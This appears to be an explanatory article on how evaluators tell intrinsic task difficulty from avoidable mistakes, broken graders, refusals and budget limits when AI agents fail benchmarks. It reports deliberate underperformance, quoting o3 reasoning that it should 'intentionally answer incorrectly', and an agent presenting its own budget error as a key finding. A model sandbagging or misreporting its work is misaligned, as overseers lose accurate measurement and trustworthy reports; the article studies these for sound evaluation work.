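# Telling hard tasks from avoidable mistakes when AI agents fail

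## What can make an agent fail

An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retries. Companies, government institutes and academics test agents by setting them tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program or rebooking an airline passenger. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. A grader, which may be code, another language model or a person, marks each run as a pass or a fail. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with their graders, and its headline result is usually the share of runs that passed.

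Evaluators can't tell from that share why the other runs failed. The agent may have lacked the ability, had it but made a mistake, or done nothing wrong. To find out, evaluators mostly use the trajectory, the full record of a run's instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. Some researchers call it a transcript or a log.

### One failed run

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, which announced one of the company's earlier models, describes a run on τ²-bench, a benchmark where the agent works in customer service. A customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later than booked. The airline's policy bars flight changes on such tickets, and the benchmark's designers expected the agent to refuse. The model noticed that the policy lets any passenger change cabin, so it planned to upgrade the ticket out of basic economy and then move the flights, which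 the policy allows for the other classes. The grader marked the run as a failure.

An evaluator who sees only the word "fail" can't tell which of five causes produced it. The test may be broken, with a grader that rejects a good solution. The set-up may have interfered, for example because the booking tool returned errors or the model declined the whole job on safety grounds. The agent may be unable to apply a long policy to a particular case, or it may be able to but have misread one line this time. It may also have failed on purpose.

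The trajectory narrows down the cause considerably. The agent wrote "Basic economy cannot be modified. This is clear in the policy", then looked for a route that the rules left open, noting that it would cost the customer more. So it hadn't missed the rule, and it was plainly trying to help. Anthropic regards the route as legitimate and the failure as a technicality. That seems right given the policy's wording, though an airline manager who meant to ban changes by any route would disagree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build such tests, offers a useful standard: two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. This task doesn't meet that standard, whichever expert is right.

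### The five causes

Broken tests are common enough that an evaluator should suspect one early. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and found faults in 25. The faults were answer keys that contradicted the written policy, ambiguous instructions, and errors in the database or grading code.

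Refusals and set-up faults come from the model's safety training or from the software around the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 attempts by AI agents at hacking exercises. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another set off its provider's policy violation detector in 30%. Neither figure measures how well those agents can hack. Kirgis and colleagues cite a simpler fault, in a case where researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

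Agents sometimes fail because they lack ability, which is what most readers assume when they see a low score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to investigate research questions that human researchers had already studied. Those researchers reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. The study's team then spent over a hundred hours on the logs. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. The team attributed this to a lack of judgment.

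A slip is a mistake on a task that the agent can do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found clear examples in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, with no tools and almost no scaffold. They counted 132 failures to carry out simple procedures on text, mostly by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

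An agent may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that doing too well on science questions would count against it, and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Someone who saw only its score on those questions would be unable to tell the deliberate errors from ignorance.

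The causes can also combine. For example, a tool may return only half a file, which is a set-up fault, and the agent may carry on without noticing, which could be a slip or the best it can do. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) add in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that one flawed step early in a run can affect everything after it, so the visible error may appear long after its cause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sorts failures into three groups instead of five, a scheme best discussed with the rerun experiments it came from.

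### Counting successes over several runs

Language models produce text partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. Two measures describe what happens over k runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If every run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

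With p at 75%, three runs give a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%. With ten runs, pass@10 is nearly 100% and pass^10 is below 6%.

Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take an agent that passed four runs out of six. Those six runs form 15 possible pairs. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 14/15, or 93%. Six pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 6/15, or 40%.

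Pass@k and pass^k are most useful together, because an average pass rate hides how failures are spread across tasks. For example, two agents might each pass 75% of their runs. The first has a 75% chance of passing each task on any run, while the second always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest. Over three runs per task, the first has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%, while the second has 75% on both. The first agent's failures look like slips, while the second's look like missing ability or broken tests.

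Real models come close to both patterns. In the results of Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right on a single try, 97.9% right at least once in four tries, and 97.5% right all four times. So nearly all of its few errors were on questions it got wrong all four times. The much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 68.7%, 83.6% and 52.6% on the same measures, so about half of the questions it missed on a single try were ones it could get right at least once in four.

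### Hard for whom, and with what

Questions that defeat GPT-6.2 Astra every time aren't necessarily hard for people. Kelly and colleagues kept only question families whose original version at least three of four human testers had solved. Across 19 categories, the researchers compared people's accuracy on all 315 candidate questions, before that filter, with the models' accuracy on the 136 that remained after it and a later quality check. Categories that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model difficulty. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while models did badly at counting objects in pictures, one of the easiest categories for people. The exact correlation should be treated with caution, because people and models answered different sets of questions and the researchers had chosen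 every question because at least one model got it wrong. Still, a reversal this broad makes human intuition a poor guide to what will be difficult for a model.

Agents also differ in which tasks they fail. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

An agent can also fail because its budget is too small. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) an agent may use before the run stops. In AISI's collection of short hacking tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the cap was 10 million tokens or more. A longer exercise called The Last Ones would take a human expert around 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so it would have looked impossible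 in a test capped at 5 million.

A larger budget doesn't fix every failure. AISI found that on HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Kelly and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning effort also varied by type of question within a single model. When they cut Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. They counted a success only if the model answered every version of a question correctly in every run. Too little time to think is therefore a small part of what makes the visual questions hard for that model.

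Calling a task hard means that agents with a certain ability, set of tools and budget tend to fail it. A failure that persists after extra budget has stopped helping is about as close to intrinsic difficulty as an evaluator can get, but next year's agents may still succeed at the task.

### Avoidable compared with what

A failure is avoidable if the agent could have done better. The idea is older than AI. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion, including any mistakes.

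Psychologists who design tests have a mathematical version, which Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, recommend to AI evaluators along with several rival models. A test taker who has every skill that an item requires still gets it wrong with some slip probability s. One who lacks a skill still gets it right with some guess probability g. How much a single failure reveals depends heavily on s. Say an evaluator starts out undecided, at 50%, on whether an agent has the skills for a task, and puts g at 5%. If capable agents slip one time in ten, a failure brings the evaluator's confidence down to about 10%. If the task is long and capable agents slip six times in ten, the same failure brings it down only to 39%. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is just Bayes' rule.)

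An agent can make the same avoidable mistake every time it attempts a task, so a few repeats may not show whether the task is hard. Jo and Wilson warn that AI systems' errors are often not independent, because they shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context.

Calling a failure "avoidable" requires a stated comparison, because a failure can be avoidable by one change and not by another. The usual comparisons are with another attempt under the same conditions, a better scaffold (taken broadly to include clearer instructions, more tools or a larger budget), and more training. Kelly and colleagues wrote each of their questions in four closely matched versions. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three versions together produced 11 failures in 324 runs.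 For most of those models, another attempt at the version they failed was unlikely to succeed, but a slight change of wording would very likely have fixed the problem.

The airline run has the same structure. *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi's commentary on the release, quotes Anthropic's technical documentation for the model, which says that the upgrade trick persisted across several evaluation checkpoints. Trying again, even with another snapshot of the model, therefore didn't reliably produce a pass. But the trick disappeared once Anthropic's researchers reworded the policy to say that it ruled out every path to a changed flight, so the failure was entirely avoidable with clearer instructions.

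Sometimes a better scaffold doesn't fix the failures people hoped it would. Before the open-ended research experiment, two thirds of the coauthors surveyed said scaffold limitations might explain a failed run. The team reran one experiment with a different model and scaffold, and R&D World reports that nearly every failure mode recurred. This is decent evidence that the scaffold wasn't the main cause, though it rules out only the alternatives the team tried.

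Comparing an agent with what it could do after more training is the loosest of the three comparisons. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 85.7% of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on a single try, and its successor Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4%, so many of the older model's failures were in a sense avoidable. But almost any failure is avoidable with unlimited training, so calling one avoidable in this sense is informative only if we specify how much training we mean, and of what kind.

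### Why the cause matters

One reason to tell these causes apart is that they need different remedies. A broken grader has to be repaired, and a missing tool has to be installed. Retries or a checking step can help with slips, but not with an agent that lacks the ability to do the task. If a model fails on purpose, its low scores on other tasks become suspect too.

The cause of a failure also determines what can be concluded about the model, and it's easy to get this wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When asked to run a small pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do. Human evaluators can make the same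 error with higher stakes when they argue that a system is safe because it failed a dangerous task, or when they forecast progress from the length of tasks that agents can complete.

The evaluator first checks the test, because an agent can't pass if the grader rejects right answers. If the test is sound, the evaluator repeats the run to see whether the agent fails every time or only sometimes. The evaluator then estimates the task's difficulty from other agents' results, or from the task itself if there are none. The next step is to read the trajectory for a possible cause, then check it by changing one thing and running the agent again. Software that predicts failures could shorten this work if it responds to what happens in the run and not only to how hard the task looks. Safety arguments and forecasts come last because they depend on the diagnosis.

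## First check: could the task have been passed at all?

A failed run is weak evidence about an agent if no agent could have passed the task under the same conditions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) advises evaluators to deal first with faults outside the agent's control, because these confound any measurement of the agent.

Evaluators have five things to check: whether the agent got complete and correct instructions, whether its tools worked, whether the grader would accept a right answer, whether the agent really tried, and whether it had enough time and tokens. They can often check the first three before any agent runs. Many task authors supply a reference solution, which the evaluator can run in the test environment to see whether the grader passes it. If it fails, something in the task is broken. Even if it passes, the task may be unfair,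 because the author's solution meets any requirement that the author built into the grader but forgot to put in the instructions.

### Instructions

Faulty instructions sometimes leave an obvious trace. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe tests that government AI institutes from several countries ran together. One test used InterCode, a set of 79 hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string. The prompt for one exercise told the agent to use a file named encrypt.txt, but the file was actually named encrypt.py. In the trajectory, the agent tries to open encrypt.txt and gets the error "No such file or directory", while a folder listing shows encrypt.py. Seah and colleagues blame the misprint for four failures in ten attempts. A more careful agent might have opened encrypt.py, so these failures do reveal a weakness, but not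 in the codebreaking skill that the designers wanted to measure.

A requirement missing from the instructions is harder to spot, because nothing in the trajectory looks like an error. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In the query-optimize task, the grader required a database file to stay identical, byte for byte, but the instructions never mentioned this. To find a fault like this, the evaluator has to compare the instructions with the grader's code. A good place to start is a task where many agents fail on the same condition.

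Instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider can also contradict each other. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case where the benchmark's instructions were to abstain, but the scaffold's prompt encouraged the agent to return as much context as possible. A reader couldn't see this conflict in a trajectory that contains only the benchmark's part of the prompt.

### Tools

Broken tools usually leave signs, such as "command not found" messages, permission errors, dropped connections and outputs that stop halfway. Both models that Seah and colleagues tested failed another InterCode exercise in all ten attempts. In the trajectory, an agent tried to download a file, but its virtual machine couldn't resolve the web address. The researchers then opened the same file in an ordinary browser, so the virtual machine was very likely at fault.

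Some tasks are impossible in the environment the designers released. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop task about a computer's battery percentage, where the folder that should have held this information was empty. In another task, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine, and the next gave it a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots.

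Error messages don't prove that the tools caused the failure, though. Seah and colleagues searched for phrases like "Timeout" and "Service unavailable" and found them in 40% of one model's failed attempts but only 13% of the other's. Both models faced the same exercises, so the gap probably comes partly from how the models worked. For example, an agent that writes a very slow program will also see a timeout. They add that these exercises could still be solved in other ways. A better test is to count how often the same error appears in successful runs of the same task. If it's equally common there, it probably isn't the cause.

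Tasks can also break after release, when a software package, website or public interface changes. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 Terminal-Bench tasks, 12 of which had this problem. AI auditors that read the task files were bad at detecting it, and the cheaper ones agreed only weakly about which tasks it affected. Rerunning the reference solution was much more reliable.

### The grader

A grader can reject right answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the task's purpose. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this problem in a benchmark of 500 tasks. Each task gives the agent a description of a problem in a real program, and the grader runs hidden tests on the agent's fix. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and they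 found material flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. A fix that worked perfectly but used another name crashed the tests on import. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One such task came from a code change that fixed three separate issues, but the description covered only the last, so models often fixed that issue correctly and failed the tests for the other two. (This could equally count as a fault in the instructions, since adding the missing issues to the description would repair it.)

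The evidence for such a fault is often in the grader's output, like the import error above, rather than in the agent's actions. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want logs to include the grader's input, rubric and decision. Without them, the evaluator sees that a sensible fix failed but not why.

Sometimes the instructions and the grader contradict each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The instructions told the agent to list drugs in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of characters, but the grader looked for the drug's name, "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The benchmark's creators confirmed this and 11 other defects, which had survived several rounds of human review.

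A language model used as a judge can also grade inconsistently. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the judge for MCP-Atlas, another agent benchmark, changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks, and rejected a correct paraphrase in 47. An evaluator can check for this by submitting a known correct answer twice, then once more in different words.

### Effort

*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, UK AISI's study of hacking exercises, describes an agent that failed because it didn't try. The researchers gave nine models from two unnamed developers ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, for a total of 6,390 attempts. The agents could run code, take programs apart and submit flags as often as they liked. The pass rates alone would have hidden a serious fault in the results for one model, labelled B4.

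The researchers read a sample of failed runs and then counted the messages in every run. Most runs had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 tended to succeed. But about 30% of B4's runs had around 800 messages, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the apology into the submit tool, which only checks proposed flags. The scaffold replied that the submission was incorrect, and the model apologised again. B4 called the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

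B4's pass rate therefore can't support any conclusion about the tasks it refused, since B4 might have solved many of them or none. AISI's shorter summary omits B4's refusals. It also attributes the less frequent refusals and the policy warnings to two different agents, while the full account attributes both to one model, B5.

Other models stopped working partway through without openly refusing, which AISI calls a soft refusal. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote long summaries. Message counts also helped identify these runs. The scaffold sent a "continue" prompt whenever a model replied without using a tool, so many of these prompts in a run could signal a soft refusal. Three models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. On ten unsolved tasks, these three declared the task unsolvable, asked for information or gave the user instructions in 20 to 60%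 of their messages.

A soft refusal is hard to tell from a genuine failure. One model gave up, saying it couldn't reach the program files it needed. The set-up was at fault if those files should have been there, but if the task deliberately allowed access only over a network, the model had misunderstood the task. An agent may also give up because it has run out of ideas, which suggests that it lacks the ability. The tendency to quit can differ a lot between models. In the joint exercise, one model abandoned roughly 40% of its failed runs and the other fewer than 10%.

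Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals on a set of hacking tasks using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. They switched to a language model that reads the whole run and assigns one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. A failure may fairly count against an agent's ability if the agent refuses at first but then makes real progress (partial refusal), but it shouldn't count if the agent never attempts the task (critical refusal).

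This kind of automated reading is fairly cheap. AISI paid about £30 to scan 90 failed runs for one type of statement. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 runs would cost around £2,100, probably less because successful runs are shorter.

### Budget

Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on their repaired version of Terminal-Bench ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with one scaffold to 68% with another, though the scaffolds didn't all run the same models. When the researchers raised the time limit to 32 times the original, most of a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT 5.4 disappeared. With the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points. This suggests that the lower-scoring scaffold had trailed mostly because it was slower.

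A run that ends at its limit didn't necessarily fail because of the limit. In AISI's study, an attempt stopped only when the agent found the flag, filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Every failed attempt therefore ended at a limit, including B4's apologies. The end of the trajectory is a better guide to whether the limit caused the failure. More time might have helped an agent that was still making progress, but probably not one that was repeating the same command. Seah and colleagues found three or more identical tool calls in a row in 29% of one model's runs and 12% of the other's.

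The reference solution gives a minimum budget. Buchanan and colleagues raised tight limits until the reference solution and the grader had at least 1.5 times what they needed. This is a low minimum, since running a reference solution doesn't include the time needed to find the answer.

### What removing broken tasks does to a score

Kirgis and colleagues' audit of τ-Bench's airline tasks shows how large an effect such faults can have, and why the corrected score needs careful reading. The team looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks where the more capable agents did relatively worse. They had two language models examine the failed runs, then checked each task by hand.

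Of the 25 flawed tasks, nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. In another, the grader rejected correct cancellations because of a data-type error. When the team removed all 25, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

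The removed tasks made up exactly half of the benchmark, so their own average, x, follows from the two published figures:

(25 × 40.0% + 25 × x) / 50 = 20.8%, which gives x = 1.6%.

The score doubled because the team dropped 25 tasks that almost no model passed five times in a row. The evidence that those tasks were broken is the faults the team found in each one, not the doubled score, because dropping 25 sound but very hard tasks would have had the same effect. The models also wouldn't necessarily score 40% on a repaired benchmark. They would score about 20% overall if the 25 tasks were still too hard after repair, and 70% if every model always passed them.

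Auditors also disagree about which tasks are flawed. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 of the same 50 tasks, but only 20 were on both lists. The language models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less selective, flagging 35 and 33 tasks respectively.

Repairing faulty tasks and rerunning the agents is more informative than removing the tasks. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired tasks and reran 19 agents, individual scores changed by up to 12 points, but the ranking stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.958). Most of the change came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%. Agents had often solved these tasks before the repair but had been marked as failing.

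### The bias in auditing only failures

Kirgis and colleagues gave their language models a rubric whose first step is to stop unless the benchmark marked the run as a failure. An audit like this can find right answers that the grader rejected, but it can't find wrong answers that the grader accepted, so its corrections can only raise the score.

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs, but the grader is wrong on 15% of the passes and 15% of the failures. Auditing only the 60 failures finds nine that should have passed, which raises the score to 49. Auditing the 40 passes as well finds six that should have failed, which lowers the score to 43. Dong and colleagues audited 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. They acknowledge that their sample can't reveal false passes.

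False passes aren't rare. *Veritas* describes a way to look for them: damage a correct solution and check whether it still passes. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks still gave the reference solution full marks after the auditors removed one block of its changes. Some of the repairs to Terminal-Bench made tasks stricter, and the two weakest agents scored lower afterwards.

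OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also contains indirect evidence. It estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken, but reports that frontier models had reached an 80.3% pass rate. If both figures are right, models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which human reviewers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also remember answers from their training. In SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention.

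To guard against this bias, Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling passed runs as well as failed ones, especially successes that took suspiciously few steps. AISI looked for successful runs so short that the agent must have guessed the flag or the grader must have been broken, and found none.

The audits' headline figures are also hard to compare because auditors select tasks differently. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks, usually without showing it any runs. Their figure covers a much broader sample than OpenAI's 59.4%, which comes only from tasks that a strong model often failed.

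| Audit | What the auditors examined | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | All 50 τ-Bench airline tasks | 50% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 often-failed tasks out of 500 | 59.4% of the 138 |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | About 30% of the 731 |
| Buchanan and colleagues | All 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks | 31% |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 failed runs on computer-use tasks | 15.3% of verdicts |
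| Wang and colleagues | 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks | 25.7% (major faults) |

If OpenAI's engineers had found no faults in the other 362 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark would be 16%. The figure from Wang and colleagues may be somewhat too high, since human reviewers fully confirmed only 73% of a sample of the major faults.

### Would better tests make this unnecessary?

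Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that evaluators should just build better tests. Most of the faults above are design mistakes that a well-made test wouldn't have. On this view, reading trajectories is a laborious way to make up for careless design.

Auditors can find many faults without any trajectories. Tu and colleagues' tool audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. On ScienceAgentBench, one model found 10 of the 12 confirmed defects from the task files alone and 11 when it could also see an agent's attempt. This isn't an independent test, because the same tool had discovered those 12 defects in the first place. Reading trajectories still helps. When Wang and colleagues compared it with static checks on eight benchmarks, it led them to flag 8.5% more tasks with major faults.

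Kirgis and colleagues reply that even rigorous designers can't foresee everything an agent will do, especially on long tasks. Recent benchmarks support this. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks, with three experts reviewing each problem. After finding that many unfair tasks remained, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI-assisted review and deliberate attempts to cheat it before release, but users still filed more than 50 defect reports within months.

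Better design also can't remove faults that depend on the agent. Whether a time limit is fair depends partly on how fast the scaffold is, and B4 would have refused to attempt even a flawless set of hacking tasks.

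## Running the same task again: what mixed results show

Once the test looks sound, the simplest way to learn more about a failure is to run the same agent on the task again, with the same instructions, tools and budget. If the agent passes on the second try, it can probably do the task, and the first failure was probably a slip. If it keeps failing, each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task. Researchers often call one agent paired with one task a unit, and a unit is mixed if some runs succeed and others fail.

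### How many runs a verdict needs

A handful of runs will often miss that a unit is mixed. If an agent succeeds on each run independently with probability q, the chance that r runs include both a success and a failure is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r.

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every run succeeds and the chance that every run fails. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 27% chance of a mixed result in three runs and a 65% chance in ten. The figures are the same for an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time, but that agent fails all three runs 73% of the time, so it will usually look incapable. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to warn that the share of mixed units in a study partly depends on how many runs the researchers did.

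When every run fails, an evaluator can still put a ceiling on the success rate. The usual choice is the highest rate at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The ceiling on the agent's success rate is 63% after three straight failures, 45% after five, 26% after ten and 5% after sixty. It falls to 1% only after about 300. So an agent that has failed a task five times out of five may still succeed almost half the time.

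The number of runs an evaluator needs therefore depends on the conclusion they want to draw. One genuine success is enough to show that the agent can do the task at least sometimes. If the agent's success rate is 20%, 14 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Showing that an agent can't do a task takes far more runs, and the number depends on how often somebody might try. Five failures may satisfy a customer who would give up after two attempts, but they are weak evidence that an attacker who can try hundreds of times would fail.

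The formulas assume independent runs with the same success rate. If a server goes down for an afternoon, twenty failures from that afternoon amount to one piece of evidence. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the sensible precaution of running each task five times and discarding runs that ended because credit ran out or the test environment stopped working before calculating the agent's consistency. The ceiling also applies only to the conditions tested.

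### Lee's study of Toolathlon

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used cases where a model had mixed results on a task to study what separates an agent's successes from its failures. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that involve 604 tools across 32 applications, including Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. Each task takes about 20 rounds of tool use. Twenty-two models attempted each task three times, and all three runs were available for 2,286 pairs of model and task. Models failed every run in 65.0% of these pairs, succeeded in every run in 12.5%, and had mixed results in 22.5%.

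Lee argues that many agent failures are lapses on tasks the agent is able to do. Of the 515 mixed units, 267 had one success and 248 had two, which leaves 782 failed runs. The 1,485 units that always failed add another 4,455. About 15% of all failures therefore happened on tasks that the same model solved in another run. The true share of lapses is probably higher, because three runs are too few to catch every occasional success, though some of the units that always failed may involve broken tasks.

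To compare the runs within a unit, Lee first finds the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs on that task. This shared set leaves out runs by the model's own family, so that no model is compared with itself or its relatives. If C is the shared set and T is the set of tools used in a particular run, the run's overlap score is

|T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|,

or the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. A run scores 1 if it uses exactly the shared tools, and loses points both for missing a shared tool and for adding another. The score ignores the order of the calls and what the agent typed into each tool.

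In one task, the agent had to create a milestone on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The shared set had three tools: one to fetch structured data, one to write a file and one to declare the task finished. The model GLM-4.6 solved the task in six steps on one run. On another run, it switched to a tool for fetching web pages, made 32 more calls outside the shared set and never wrote the file.

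The difference was much smaller in most units. Across the 488 mixed units with enough data, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). In about 40% of those units, the successful runs scored no higher than the failed ones.

The gap also appeared late. In 454 units, Lee found no clear difference halfway through the run, a gap of 0.015 at three quarters of the way through, and a gap of 0.039 at the end. After an agent called a tool outside the shared set, the chance that its next call would also be outside the set rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. Lee concludes that agents usually drift off course gradually, with each stray step making another more likely, rather than through a single wrong turn early on.

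### Did the stray steps cause the failures?

Lee presents these results as causal evidence. Each unit contains runs of the same model on the same task, so neither ability nor difficulty can explain why one run succeeded and another failed. Lee argues that only randomness in the model's output can explain the difference.

This argument makes the runs comparable at the start. But how far a run strays is determined later, and may be a symptom of whatever made the run fail. For example, a tool might return an error, after which the agent tries several other tools and eventually gives up. The error would then explain both the straying and the failure. Runs may also differ for reasons other than randomness in the model. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) note in *MultiVerse* that Toolathlon depends on live services, which can behave differently from one run to the next.

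A run may also lack shared tools because it failed. In the GitHub task, two of the three shared tools are used at the end of the job. A run that used the two fetching tools and then got stuck would have one of the three shared tools and one extra, for an overlap score of 1/4. If it had gone on to write the file and declare the task finished, it would have scored 3/4, even though it had strayed by the same one extra tool.

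This could explain the late gap as well as gradual drift does. The gap more than doubles in the last quarter of the run, when successful runs would be using the finishing tools. The result holds when Lee adjusts for run length, drops the most influential task, or ignores tools named after the application in question, though the gap shrinks to between 0.036 and 0.053. None of these checks removes the finishing tools, which would be an easy and fairly decisive test.

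The 22.7-point figure isn't conclusive. An agent that takes an unusual but workable route may need several unusual tools in a row, and the effect was nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points).

Lee also estimates that if a monitor restarted the one-third of runs with the lowest overlap when they were three quarters complete, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate assumes that the restarted runs would follow the shared tools as closely as successful runs do. But an ordinary restart is just another attempt, and the average success rate in mixed units is about 49%, so the real gain might be half as large.

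Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could cause both the straying and the failures, and proposes an experiment to test this. Researchers would copy a run at the three-quarter point, steer one copy back towards the shared tools, and let the other continue. The study is good evidence that the same model often passes a task on some runs and fails it on others, but until someone does this experiment, its evidence about why is much weaker.

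### Why identical runs differ

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero, a model always picks the likeliest token, so in theory it should repeat itself exactly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested this with three models and two scaffolds on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran every combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the model's usual temperature, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Across ten runs of the benchmark with the same settings, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs, and results still varied at temperature zero.

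The runs separated early, usually within the first 1% of the text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens while planning a change to Django, a web framework. One run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

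This doesn't contradict Lee's finding that the gap appears late, because the two studies measure different things. Both Django runs began by calling the same tool, a command line, but with different commands. Lee's score records only tool names, so it would have treated the two calls as identical. It could easily miss early differences that matter.

Part of the remaining randomness comes from the server running the model, because its rounding can vary slightly with the other requests it is handling. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), restarting the server changed 24.6% of the generated texts but only 1.4% of the grades. Restarts reproduced every text exactly under a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of other requests.

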